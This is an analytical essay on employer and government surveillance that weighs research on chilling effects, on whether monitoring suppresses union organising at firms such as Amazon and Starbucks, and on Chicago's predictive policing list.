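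Grittner and Johnson found that complaints to OSHA generally led inspectors towards places with more injuries. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries went up and complaints went down.

The union forecast becomes less accurate too if workers move their complaints to a private chat, because the spike in negative posts that Amazon treats as a warning sign never appears. The techyes copy also quotes Whole Foods telling users of its heat map that the survey score would probably be "the first score to improve based on your efforts". A manager could raise that score by treating staff better, or by making it clear that bad answers cause trouble.

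### Keeping repairs apart from forecasts

Employers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that a hotline is useless if nobody analyses the complaints, and that a company with thousands of posts needs some way to count them. In the article Rutgers republished, a former Amazon human resources manager pointed out that the company's 2020 tool could also help in a severe storm by rerouting orders so that warehouse staff could stay at home.

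The problem, then, is who receives the count of complaints more than the counting itself. An employer could send complaints to maintenance and safety staff, but keep them out of any model that includes union activity and away from the staff who respond to that activity. Brayne proposes similar firewalls between public agencies, along with safe harbours where people can use a service without putting themselves at risk. Frerick and colleagues want states to limit the worker data that employers may collect.

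Different complaints need different protection. To repair a fan, a company needs to know where it is but not who reported it. An investigation of harassment usually needs a name in the end, though garbled surveys can first show how common the problem is. Boudreau and colleagues point out that managers cannot punish a supervisor severely based on a garbled survey, because software may have generated the report. Complaints about pay are the hardest to separate from signs of organising, because low pay is both a grievance and a common reason to organise, and the people who could raise wages often want to keep a union out.

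Workers also have to trust the firewall, which they cannot inspect. A union or outside body that received complaints first and passed on the problem without the worker's name would be easier to trust than an employer's promise. Even a formal separation may not last. From 2011 the US Department of Labor had an agreement that generally kept immigration enforcement away from active wage investigations, so that workers would report underpayment. The department has since ended it, according to *Paul DeCamp Quoted in KQED on End of Federal Labor and Immigration*, a page from the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An employer could also drop its own firewall and, unless it had deleted the old complaints, feed years of them into the forecast.

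## Does surveillance make people silence themselves?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful conduct because they fear that someone will watch, judge or punish them for it, as when a worker stops posting about broken fans because she has read about Atlas. The term comes from American law, where the Supreme Court used it in the 1950s when it struck down anti-communist statutes that went too far. Most research on chilling effects still concerns governments rather than employers.

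Measuring silence is difficult because a researcher has to know what people would have said otherwise. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, quote the law professor Daniel Solove, who says that if judges take people at their word, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but if judges insist on proof, people will often be unable to produce it. Researchers have tried to get round this by comparing behaviour before and after surveillance became news, reminding people of surveillance in an experiment, and interviewing people who believe someone is watching them.

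### What people read after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the NSA collected phone records and, through a programme called PRISM, data from internet companies. People learned more about the surveillance while it continued much as before, so researchers could look for a change in behaviour that month.

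In a 2016 article, the Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney used Wikipedia traffic to study whether surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive topics. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism terms on a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

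An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also fitted this equation to the 32 monthly totals:

views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the existing monthly growth, *c* is the sudden drop, *d* is the change in trend, and "after" equals 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. Views of all 48 articles together dropped suddenly by about 995,000, a third of the May total, but the trend did not change significantly.

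The article on Hamas distorted these figures. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was 24%, and the trend went from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. Penney took this as a sign of a lasting effect. Leaving the article out is reasonable, because the war clearly drew those readers, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on doing so.

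Views of Wikipedia as a whole also fell that month. Penney therefore compared the terrorism articles that 415 online raters had found most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2% | No |
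| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the falls in traffic were 25% for terrorism articles and 7% for domestic security articles. A chilling effect would produce such a gap. But he estimated each group's fall separately and did not test whether one was larger than another, and with so few months of data, a fall of 26% and one of 19% may differ only by chance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent extra readers to terrorism articles, so some of June's drop may be interest returning to normal.

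Penney borrowed his design from *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014), which followed Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Independent raters judged whether each search might cause trouble with the government and, separately, with a friend. Penney cites a 5% fall in searches for certain sensitive terms, while one version of Marthews and Tucker's paper gives roughly 10% for those most likely to cause trouble with the government.

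Press coverage overstated this finding. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for "forbidden words" a wild exaggeration. It described a small but definite change in the United States and none in other countries. In a note published in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker acknowledged that there were many reasons to expect no effect.

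Google's published figures are also hard to interpret because they show a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches. If 1,000 people look up a term every week while total searches grow from 1 million to 1.1 million, the term's share falls by 9% even though nobody has searched for it less. Comparing sensitive terms with harmless ones corrects for this growth, which dilutes both, but not for people who moved to another search engine because of surveillance. Those people still looked up what they wanted, much as a worker might move a complaint from the feedback board to a private chat.

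### Voicing an unpopular opinion

Reading alone at home is different from speaking up in front of colleagues. Elizabeth Stoycheff, who teaches journalism at Wayne State University in Detroit, studied speech, starting from a theory called the spiral of silence. In this theory, people who think they are in a minority tend to keep their views to themselves. Others then hear those views less often, underestimate how common they are, and go quiet too. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she examined in her article how government surveillance changes the link between believing one is in a minority and staying quiet.

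In an online survey experiment, Stoycheff used a subtle reminder of government monitoring and measured how willing people were to voice a political opinion online, given what they thought most others believed. The results suggested a silencing effect on people who saw themselves as the minority, which was strongest among those who considered the surveillance justified. People who objected to surveillance paid less attention to whether others agreed with them.

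An experiment of this kind avoids the main weakness of the Wikipedia study, because a war or bombing in the news affects everyone taking the survey alike. However, it measures what people say they would do, and in practice they may speak up more or less than they predict. A reminder on a screen also lasts only a few minutes. An effect that appears only among people who feel outnumbered and approve of surveillance rests on a smaller part of the sample, so the finding needs repeating before anyone estimates its size.

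The result is still relevant to union drives, where discontented workers often don't know that others agree with them.

### Whom people will be seen with

Murray and colleagues studied people with much more reason to be afraid. They interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, human rights workers and journalists. All of them had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewers asked them when they had realised they were under surveillance and what they had changed as a result.

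Many had censored themselves. One Ugandan who used to speak plainly on television now talked "in parables" because the station's owners also feared trouble. A Zimbabwean artist had turned down well-paid work to avoid clashing with the authorities. Some found ways round the problem. Another Zimbabwean, well known enough to feel partly protected, said that about a third of their tweets came from other people, including government employees, who were afraid to raise a subject themselves.

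The findings on association matter more for organising. People avoided anyone they believed to be under surveillance, and those under surveillance noticed friends drifting away. "I don't associate with politically charged people on social media," said one Ugandan, who feared being labelled. Activists also stopped trusting each other, because anyone might be an informer and nobody could prove otherwise. One Zimbabwean activist described giving up on big demonstrations and holding small ones with trusted friends. Another described needing a "chain of trust" before mobilising anyone, which protects a group but limits its size.

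Interviews can reveal things that page counts cannot, such as why a demonstration shrank, but they can't show how common the reaction is. Murray and colleagues chose people who had been watched or thought they had, used no comparison group, and deliberately gave no tallies. The fears were also more severe than those most workers face, since interviewees in Zimbabwe talked about forced disappearance. However, everyone they interviewed was still working to hold the government to account, so the sample leaves out people whom surveillance had frightened into giving up.

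The researchers argue that reactions differ between countries more in degree than in kind, and they cite research on anti-fracking protests in Britain. Local people who felt strongly about the issue stayed away because police were filming, and some landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them. In *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (2023), a companion article on Zimbabwe, Stevens, Fussey, Murray and two co-authors stress how diverse the effects are. People seldom simply stop taking part. They change their wording, the company they keep or their phone number, and a survey that asks only whether they still take part would miss these changes.

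### Fear of punishment or the wish to fit in

The usual explanation for self-silencing is that people weigh the chance of punishment against what they gain by acting, as a worker does when deciding whether to sign a union card. Legal scholars such as Frederick Schauer developed this account for vague laws. A speaker who can't tell where the legal line is stays well short of it and gives up some lawful speech for safety.

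Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, a book that grew out of the Wikipedia research, argues that this explains too little. Few people know the law well, and they often don't weigh the risks. Hardly anyone can have expected to go to prison for reading Wikipedia. In Penney's view, people who sense a threat tend to do what they think their group expects, often without noticing. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, gives the example of passengers who line up at a bus stop, though no rule requires it, because anyone who pushes in may be scolded.

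In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Penney lists four conditions that strengthen the tendency: observation, uncertainty about what the watcher collects or will do, personalisation (how far the threat is aimed at a particular person), and the watcher's power. According to Chen, Penney concludes that personal threats have the largest effect. In the interview, Penney also describes American immigration agents telling protesters that they are now in a database. This illustrates uncertainty, because the remark can frighten people whether or not the database exists.

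Rational fear could still explain why people avoid sensitive articles. Suppose a reader values reading an article about dirty bombs at 10 cents, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that opening it will lead to trouble costing her $200,000. Her expected loss is 20 cents, so she skips the article. Tiny risks are enough to put people off things they only mildly want to do, such as much of the reading on Wikipedia.

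A theory based on conformity, unlike one based on fear, predicts that people will follow the group they identify with, which may not be the polite majority. Penney uses this to explain why the same pressure that makes some people bland can make members of a hostile online group more hostile. But a theory that can explain both silence and aggression fits almost any result, unless the researcher says beforehand which group a person will follow.

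The right remedy depends on why workers are silent. If they fear dismissal, a credible guarantee against it should get them to speak up again. In the Bangladeshi survey, workers reported more harassment once they could deny their answers, which suggests that fear was a large part of the problem there. If workers are silent because they think everyone expects it, seeing a respected colleague speak up will help more than a guarantee.

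### The sceptics' case

In 2014 the law professor David Sklansky doubted that there was good evidence that surveillance stifles people. His doubt was fair at the time, since much of the argument rested on intuition and on novels such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and two studies from around then suggest small or passing effects.

In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert tested whether the risk of having embarrassing behaviour exposed online made people behave more conventionally, and found little sign of it. They warned that people who were already inclined to follow social norms may have chosen to take that risk. Sören Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, between May 2013 and January 2014. People took more care over privacy immediately after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". Penney's Wikipedia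 data continue for seven more months and suggest a longer-lasting change, at least when the Hamas page is excluded.

Evidence published since 2014 makes the claim that chilling effects never happen hard to defend. Stoycheff's experiment addresses the objection that something else in the news caused the change, and people interviewed said they had changed their behaviour and could explain why. None of this shows how large the effect is in ordinary life. Penney told Hendrix that the debate over whether chilling effects exist is over, which is fair, but a court or a union official usually wants to know whether an effect is large enough to matter.

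The ratings in Penney's own study are a reason for caution. Raters scored each of the 48 topics from 1 to 5 on how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, which is below the middle of the scale, though Penney points out that it was higher than the ratings for expecting trouble with the government.

The newest large study has the same strengths and weaknesses as the earlier ones. After the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many American women worried that the police could use data from period-tracking apps. In *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs*, Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber (2025) found that views of Wikipedia articles about these apps, and related Google searches, fell after publicity about the risks. They present this as proof that the risks deterred people from finding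 information.

But Public Health Post's *Period Apps After Dobbs* describes a separate survey of five states, which found that use of tracking technology rose in all five. Both results can be true, because women who already had an app may have had no need to read about it, and use might have risen even faster without the publicity. Even so, anyone who had seen only the Wikipedia figures would probably have guessed that women were abandoning the apps.

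### Being watched and being predicted

All these studies test how people behave when they know or suspect that somebody is watching. With forecasting, the watcher also claims to know what a person will do next. In the interview with Hendrix, Penney treats data processing, profiling and prediction as a separate source of chilling effects, but the evidence he describes there is about surveillance, stigma and legal threats. None of the experiments above told some people that a system would record them and others that it would also predict their behaviour. A study of that difference would need three groups: one told nothing, one told that managers read the feedback board, and one told that software uses the board to forecast unrest. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of prediction.

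Prediction may or may not make workers more cautious. A worker who knows that her manager reads the board can stay off it and talk in the car park. If a forecast also uses injuries, turnover and upvotes, she can't tell which of her actions counts against her, and she may become cautious about all of them. Or she may conclude that little she does will affect a score for a building of 2,000 people, and carry on as before. Of the conditions Penney lists, prediction increases uncertainty, but the degree of personalisation depends on whether the employer is scoring her or her site.

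### How far the findings carry over to work

Two of Penney's four conditions are unusually strong when the watcher is an employer. A supervisor knows the worker's name, sees whom she eats lunch with, and can affect next month's rota, whereas most Wikipedia readers would never hear from the NSA. The likely penalty is also easier to imagine. A warehouse worker knows what losing $800 a week would mean, while a reader who worried about the NSA could hardly have said what it might do to her.

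Even so, a worker has less to fear than a Zimbabwean activist and can leave more easily. People also become less cautious when they want something enough. Wikipedia's Hamas page got more than a million views in July 2014, during the war in Gaza, despite any worries readers had about the NSA. Similarly, monitoring may not stop a packer with a crushed hand and no sick pay. It is more likely to deter a mildly interested colleague who was going to come to a meeting to see what it was like. A union drive needs many such colleagues after the first few committed people have signed.

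Small effects could add up over an organising drive. Suppose a worker has to look up the union, answer an organiser's message, go to a meeting and sign a card, and monitoring makes each step 5% less likely. Out of 100 people who would have signed, about 81 still do (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81). This assumes that different people drop out at each step. If the same nervous people would have dropped out at any of the steps, the loss could be as low as five. No study of reading or searching can show which figure is closer to the truth, because each measured a single act that people did alone.

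Organising is collective, so the Ugandan and Zimbabwean interviews are more useful here than the larger studies, even though a warehouse is very different from a police state. Activists who lost trust in each other could still hold a small demonstration, but a union has to win a majority. Twenty friends who trust nobody else cannot do that, however determined they are.

Conformity could also work in the union's favour. If Penney is right that people under pressure follow the group they identify with, a worker whose friends have all signed may stick with them when managers start asking questions. A new recruit who knows only her supervisor may follow the supervisor instead.

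## Has monitoring been shown to reduce union organising?

No published study appears to show that monitoring reduces union organising. Monitoring can make people more careful about what they read and whom they are seen with, but that does not necessarily mean fewer of them form unions. The closest evidence comes from American union elections, which unions have won less often when their organisers noticed the employer watching workers. This evidence leaves out drives that ended before a ballot, and employers who watch workers usually use other tactics to win as well, so the effect of monitoring is hard to isolate.

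### Why prevention is hard to observe

Suppose a company scores its 200 warehouses by their risk of a union drive and closely monitors the riskiest 100. Without monitoring, 30 of those would have a drive within a year, compared with 10 of the other 100. Monitoring cuts the 30 to 15. A researcher who compares the two groups will find 15 drives at the monitored sites and 10 at the rest, and may conclude that monitoring provokes organising. To see that monitoring prevented 15 drives, she would need to estimate how many the monitored sites would have had without it.

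Political scientists face the same problem with governments. Most expect governments to crack down when people protest, but Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, point out that the statistical support for this is surprisingly weak. In their explanation, some groups never protest because the government has banned meetings or arrested their leaders, and others because they expect a crackdown. Those who protest anyway are unusually determined. A government that has tried and failed to prevent a protest may doubt that more force will work and make concessions instead, so repression does not reliably increase with protest.

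To test this, Ritter and Conrad used rain, which affects protest but does not directly affect repression. People are less willing to march in the rain, while the police follow orders in any weather. Any change in repression with the weather should therefore come from the protests. They applied this method to daily records from African provinces (1990 to 2012) and American states (1974 to 1995).

In a 2024 correction of two data errors, Ritter and Monroe (Conrad now publishes as Monroe) report that an additional protest raised their measure of repression by 0.27 in African democracies. In the other African countries, where governments are more likely to repress in advance, the effect was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that rain affects repression only through its effect on protest, which would be false if, for example, rain also kept the police indoors.

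The same selection can distort union election records. Suppose 20 strong drives would each have an 80% chance of winning an election and 20 weak ones a 40% chance. Without monitoring, unions win 24 of the 40 elections on average, or 60%. If monitoring ends all the weak drives early and cuts the strong ones' chances to 70%, unions win 14 of 20 on average. Their win rate rises to 70%, but they win ten fewer elections.

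### What union organisers reported

Kate Bronfenbrenner started her research by asking union organisers to describe their campaigns from beginning to end, according to Jacobin's *Kate Bronfenbrenner, the Union Organizer's Scholar* (2026). *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022), her congressional testimony, used the same approach on a larger scale. She drew a random sample of 753 union elections held between January 2016 and June 2021 and found contact details for the lead organiser in 610 of them. Organisers answered her questions about 286, a response rate of 47%.

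They reported employer surveillance in 32% of the elections. The figure was 14% in her earlier survey for the Economic Policy Institute's *No Holds Barred*, which covered 562 campaigns between 1999 and 2003. Frerick and colleagues describe this as a rise in electronic surveillance, but both figures cover surveillance of every kind. The figure for electronic techniques, such as tracking key cards, phone apps or location, was 11% in the later survey, and the earlier one has no separate figure.

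Bronfenbrenner asked organisers rather than employers or ordinary workers, so her figures depend on what the organisers noticed. She believes the figures greatly undercount surveillance, because a company can watch people without their knowledge. They could also overcount it, since organisers who lost may remember more surveillance than those who won.

The survey does link surveillance to election results. The table gives her preliminary figures for 2016 to 2021.

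| What the employer did | Share of elections | Union win rate when the employer did this | Union win rate when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of surveillance | 32% | 59% | 73% |
| Watched workers' social media | 13% | 63% | 69% |
| Watched workers with cameras | 18% | 65% | 69% |
| Used electronic surveillance | 11% | 61% | 69% |
| Tried to infiltrate the organising committee | 16% | 38% | 75% |
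| Fired union activists | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| Hired a consultant | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| Held compulsory meetings | 75% | 61% | 90% |

By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 14 points in the first row about once in 50 such surveys. But some employers did not oppose the union and would have had little reason to spy on workers. Among employers who campaigned against the union, the win rate was 56% with surveillance and 68% without, a gap that chance would produce about once in 16 surveys. The eight-point gap for electronic surveillance alone is based on about 31 elections and could easily be due to chance.

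Even the larger gaps may not be due to surveillance. Almost a third of employers in the survey used more than ten tactics against the union, and Bronfenbrenner's earlier research found that a union's chances fall with each additional tactic. An employer that watches workers' Facebook pages has probably also hired a consultant and held meetings, both of which have wider gaps in the table. Her testimony doesn't separate the effect of surveillance from those of the other tactics.

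Infiltration has the widest gap in the table. It is an old-fashioned form of monitoring, in which someone on the organising committee tells management what the others are planning. A well-placed informant could do a lot of harm, but a committee that lets one in may already have been disorganised.

Surveillance more than doubled between the two surveys, yet the union win rate rose from about half to 69%. Bronfenbrenner attributes this to unions moving towards employers who resist less. Non-profit organisations made up 28% of the elections in the later survey, and unions won 86% of the votes there. She adds that workers in the most hostile industries are "left waiting to organize". Hostile employers may therefore have prevented organising drives because unions expected to lose and went elsewhere, which a survey of elections cannot detect.

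### What happens when employers fire activists

Dismissing an organiser is the harshest way an employer can act on what monitoring reveals. Bronfenbrenner found that employers fired activists in 34% of elections in the earlier survey and 14% in the later one, but the average number of people fired in those campaigns rose from 2.4 to 3.7.

In the later survey, unions won 54% of elections after a firing and 71% where nobody had been fired. In the survey 20 years earlier, they also won 54% after a firing, but only 47% without one. The win rate without firings rose partly because more employers offered no resistance. If firing reliably destroyed union support, unions should have won less often after firings in the earlier survey too.

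One possible explanation for the earlier figures is that employers fired people mainly when the union was already strong and they feared losing. Another is that the firings made undecided workers angry enough to vote for the union. In the threshold model, losing one early supporter can stop everyone who was waiting for that person, so the most damage would occur before the petition. Both surveys would miss a drive that collapsed then.

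Researchers and employers' lawyers also disagree about how often illegal firings happen. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, disputes a calculation that almost one in five organisers or activists can expect to lose their jobs. It objects that most of the reinstatements used in the calculation came from informal agreements, without a labour board finding that the employer had broken the law. That is a fair point, although an employer may also settle because it expects to lose.

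The one-in-five figure also depends heavily on what share of union supporters are activists. It starts from a 1.8% chance that any supporter will be illegally fired. If employers fire only activists, and activists are a tenth of supporters, an activist's chance is 18%. If they are a fifth of supporters, it is 9%. The calculation does not measure whether the union drive survived.

### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

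Teke Wiggin studied the union drive at Amazon in Bessemer, interviewing dozens of workers and obtaining labour board records under freedom of information law. According to The American Prospect, Wiggin found that Amazon scanned workers during compulsory meetings to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Workers also received questions on their work devices that they believed were meant to find out whether they supported the union. Amazon ran a programme that followed more than 43 Facebook groups, most nominally private, and sorted posts about complaints and planned strikes for possible investigation.

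In the 2021 union election at Amazon, 1,798 workers voted against the union and 738 for it, out of 5,867 who were eligible. The count doesn't prove that Amazon's system of surveillance and discipline worked, because only 43% of eligible workers voted and nobody knows how workers would have voted without the monitoring. The American Prospect, however, took the result as proof that the system was "highly effective".

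Wiggin's findings suggest another explanation. During the campaign, Amazon relaxed its quotas, stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them, and sent human resources managers to the warehouse floor to deal with complaints. Workers were watched more closely while their jobs became more bearable. Some may have voted against the union out of fear, and others because they thought their conditions were improving. Labour board officials later called for a new election over claims that Amazon had illegally influenced the vote, and workers rejected the union again in 2022. Both sides contested that result, and a third election has not been scheduled.

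The study is strong evidence of what Amazon did and how workers experienced it. To estimate how many votes the monitoring changed, Wiggin would have needed a similar warehouse with the same meetings and relaxed quotas but no monitoring.

### Three campaigns compared

To look for patterns across employers, Reiber and colleagues collected 142 documents on Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including news reports, workers' accounts and labour board files. They marked each instance in which technology helped an employer to resist a union. They counted 33 instances of surveillance, with 16 at Amazon, 10 at Starbucks and seven at Boston University. They also found 19 instances of what they call spacing, the use of technology or rules to keep workers apart, but the evidence for it at Boston University came from just two documents.

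They chose these three campaigns because recent reporting had already identified technology as important to the employers' resistance, so their counts can't be used to estimate how often other employers behave this way. They did not regard their research as neutral. Their lead author was active in the Boston University campaign, and they deliberately left out employers' statements. Starbucks, for example, has always denied closing stores because of unions, although the labour board found otherwise.

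Their evidence also includes union victories at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse and at Starbucks. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (Reiber, Chator and colleagues, 2026) recounts how baristas in Buffalo, New York, voted 19 to 8 for a union in December 2021. By the following September, Starbucks workers had organised more than 200 stores. So monitoring does not reliably stop a popular union drive. But these workers may have succeeded despite monitoring that stopped others, like the determined protesters in Ritter and Conrad's theory.

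Reiber and colleagues think Amazon's ability to predict organising drives makes it "no surprise" that the company rarely faces a union election. They may be right, but they have no figures on what happened at the sites Amazon flagged. Elections could also be rare at Amazon because workers leave quickly, or because unions prefer employers that are easier to organise.

### Surveys of monitoring that do not measure organising

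People arguing about union busting often cite figures on how common monitoring is. Some of the most detailed come from the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. His 2026 report for Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, is titled *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. It includes a survey in which 52% of workers said their employer monitored their devices and 27% said it monitored their location. For 40%, automated tools at least partly decided their schedules or tasks.

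These answers show that many employers have the means to watch for organising. Respondents were describing their working conditions, so we can't tell from their answers whether those conditions led anyone to give up on a union.

In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey, unionised workers were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring, according to Equitable Growth. This difference could arise even if monitoring does prevent new unions. Unions may be more common in the large warehouses, hospitals and call centres that use such tools, or they may tell their members about tools that other workers never notice. Some of the workplaces probably unionised decades before the software arrived.

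In 2025 he surveyed about 1,450 existing union members and counted how many of six kinds of protection against automated management their contracts contained. Each additional kind was associated with a 0.21-point increase, on a five-point scale, in how strongly members agreed that they had meaningful input into workplace technology, after he adjusted for demographics, sector and union. This is evidence about what a union can do about monitoring once it has a contract, and it helps to explain why workers who dislike monitoring might want a union contract.

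*Bossware Comes To California*, published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labour groups, is the newest American report in this area. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, reports that it draws on the experiences of 25 workers in industries such as warehousing, health care and cleaning, and names dozens of monitoring products. The coalition is concerned that such software helps employers fight unions. Twenty-five accounts can reveal practices that a large survey would miss, but they cannot show whether union drives became rarer where employers used the software.

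### Experiments on monitoring and union support

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by deciding at random who is monitored. Employers are unlikely to allow this during a real union drive, so researchers have used hypothetical jobs instead. In an experiment registered as *Worker Voice, Monitoring, and Remote Work*, recent visitors to an employment centre in New England chose between such jobs. The researchers randomly varied how much the employer monitored staff, whether remote work was possible, and whether workers could raise concerns through a human resources department, a management-sponsored group or a union.

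Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, reports that people were willing to give up an average of 3% of their wages for a union, 4% for a human resources department that actively asked for their views, and 5% for a group in which workers and managers solved problems together. Neither of the last two was a close substitute for a union, so an employer that introduced one would not remove most of the demand for a union.

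Because the experiment assigned monitoring at random, the monitored jobs did not differ from the others in hidden ways, as real ones do. But choosing an imaginary job with a union is much easier than asking a colleague to sign a union card while a manager may be watching. Fear could stop workers from acting on the job preferences that the experiment measures.

If a company installed monitoring software at its warehouses in an order unrelated to workers' mood, such as from north to south, researchers could run a better test by counting petitions and walkouts before and after each installation. Grittner and Johnson used much the same method to study safety complaints. A study of unions would need many sites and several years, because union drives are rare. If 3% of warehouses have a drive each year and monitoring cuts that to 2%, a company with 100 sites would see one fewer drive a year, too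 small a change to distinguish from chance.

### When monitoring helps to start a drive

Monitoring can also give workers a reason to organise. Reiber and colleagues cite pro-worker news outlets that described jobs at Bessemer as isolating and exhausting, and made worse by tighter micromanagement during the pandemic. Frustrated workers then contacted the union, which began collecting cards in the summer of 2020. Wiggin found that the stress of constant surveillance drove workers to Facebook groups, where they compared grievances and discussed how to get round the monitoring. Amazon responded by monitoring the groups.

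So the same system may have helped to start the drive and then to defeat it. The workers mainly objected to having their work monitored through quotas and timed tasks, rather than to a search for union supporters. The two kinds of monitoring are hard to separate in practice, because a scanner that times a worker's breaks can also show who was away from her station and when.

Amazon's Staten Island warehouse is the better-known example because the union won there. The New York Times reported that Amazon managed people at the site largely through metrics, apps and chatbots, with minimal human contact. Workers often had to sort out their own cases, and during the pandemic the system wrongly fired some people and delayed others' benefits. Such treatment gives workers an obvious reason to want a union. But they were also living through a pandemic, and the newspaper's findings are more useful for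 understanding their grievances than for identifying who started the drive.

The political scientists Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) count mobilisation as backlash only if people took actions they would not have taken without seeing the repression. Workers who would have organised anyway over low pay don't qualify, even if they also complain about cameras. By this standard, neither Amazon warehouse is a proven case, although Bessemer comes closer because micromanagement was among the complaints that led workers to the union.

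Sun and colleagues' definition also requires people to observe the repression. Workers can resent a camera over the packing line, but they can't resent a secret risk score until they find out about it. They may then be angrier than if the company had told them about it from the start.

### When each outcome seems likelier

Monitoring can increase support for a union and still reduce organising. Suppose 80 of the 200 people in a warehouse want a union and 80% of them would sign a card, giving 64 cards when 60 are needed to petition for an election. New tracking software then annoys another 30 people into wanting a union, but only half of the 110 supporters now dare to sign. That gives 55 cards, too few to petition. An opinion poll would suggest that monitoring had backfired, while the labour board would have no record of a drive. If 60% had still dared to sign, the union would have had 66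 cards and monitoring would have made organising slightly easier.

The outcome therefore depends on whether anger spreads faster than fear. Fear probably spreads faster in the first weeks, when a few people do all the organising and most workers don't know that others agree with them. An employer that quietly identifies a restless department can transfer two people before anyone has a grievance to share. High turnover also helps the employer, because new recruits have nobody to ask what happened.

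Anger at monitoring is more likely to lead to organising when the monitoring affects everyone's daily work, as a quota does, and workers can talk about it where managers cannot monitor them. Starbucks workers, scattered across small stores, relied heavily on digital tools to find each other, which suggests that workers can organise without sharing a building. But a group chat protects them only as long as nobody in it passes information to management.

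An open crackdown is also riskier for employers when customers can see it. Bronfenbrenner found that the employers who campaigned little or not at all were concentrated in non-profits, the media and other businesses where the public has some leverage. Unions won about 90% of the elections where the employer did not campaign. A museum that fired a popular guide for organising might lose visitors and donors, whereas few shoppers would hear that a warehouse had moved an organiser to the night shift.

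## What does predictive policing show about forecasting people?

Outsiders know far more about police forecasts than about employers' forecasts, because courts, inspectors and journalists have obtained many of the records. Predictive policing uses data on past crimes and arrests to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved, and police then act on the estimate. Some software marks small areas for officers to patrol, much as Atlas ranks warehouses. Other software ranks people, as IRI's consultants did when they rated hospital staff from one to five.

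### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began a trial of the Strategic Subjects List, which named people at high risk of gun violence. The first version predicted who would be murdered using only how many people arrested alongside each person had later been killed, and how many such victims were linked to that person through a shared associate. Recent arrests counted for more. A man who had never held a gun could rank high because of the people he had been arrested with. The department gave 426 names to its district commanders and told them to act, but didn't tell them how.

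*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the trial for RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers could not assign people to the list at random, but department staff had adjusted it by hand, leaving off many people whose scores were similar to those of people on it. The researchers took 17,754 people with at least one link to a murder victim, weighted them to resemble the listed group in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact, and compared the two groups over the following year.

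People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Murders in the city fell by about four a month after the trial began, but the researchers found a similar drop when they moved the trial's start date to any of the six previous months, so the decline was already under way. People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, and 39% more likely to have some contact with the police.

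One explanation for the arrests is that police attention provoked shootings. Another, offered by the department, is that officers investigating shootings looked for suspects on the list, even though it was a list of people in danger. Saunders and colleagues favour the second explanation because the extra police contact did not account for the extra arrests and no other measure of violence rose. The estimate is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, so a few more or fewer would have changed it a great deal.

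The trial was also a weak test of prevention. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact only if they came across someone on the list, and the other five mixed the two approaches. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. The list's failure to reduce violence could therefore be due to a poor forecast, a poor response, or both.

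The department later scored far more people, reaching 399,412 by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). They included everyone arrested in a four-year period, regardless of offence or conviction, but not shooting victims who had never been arrested. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019.

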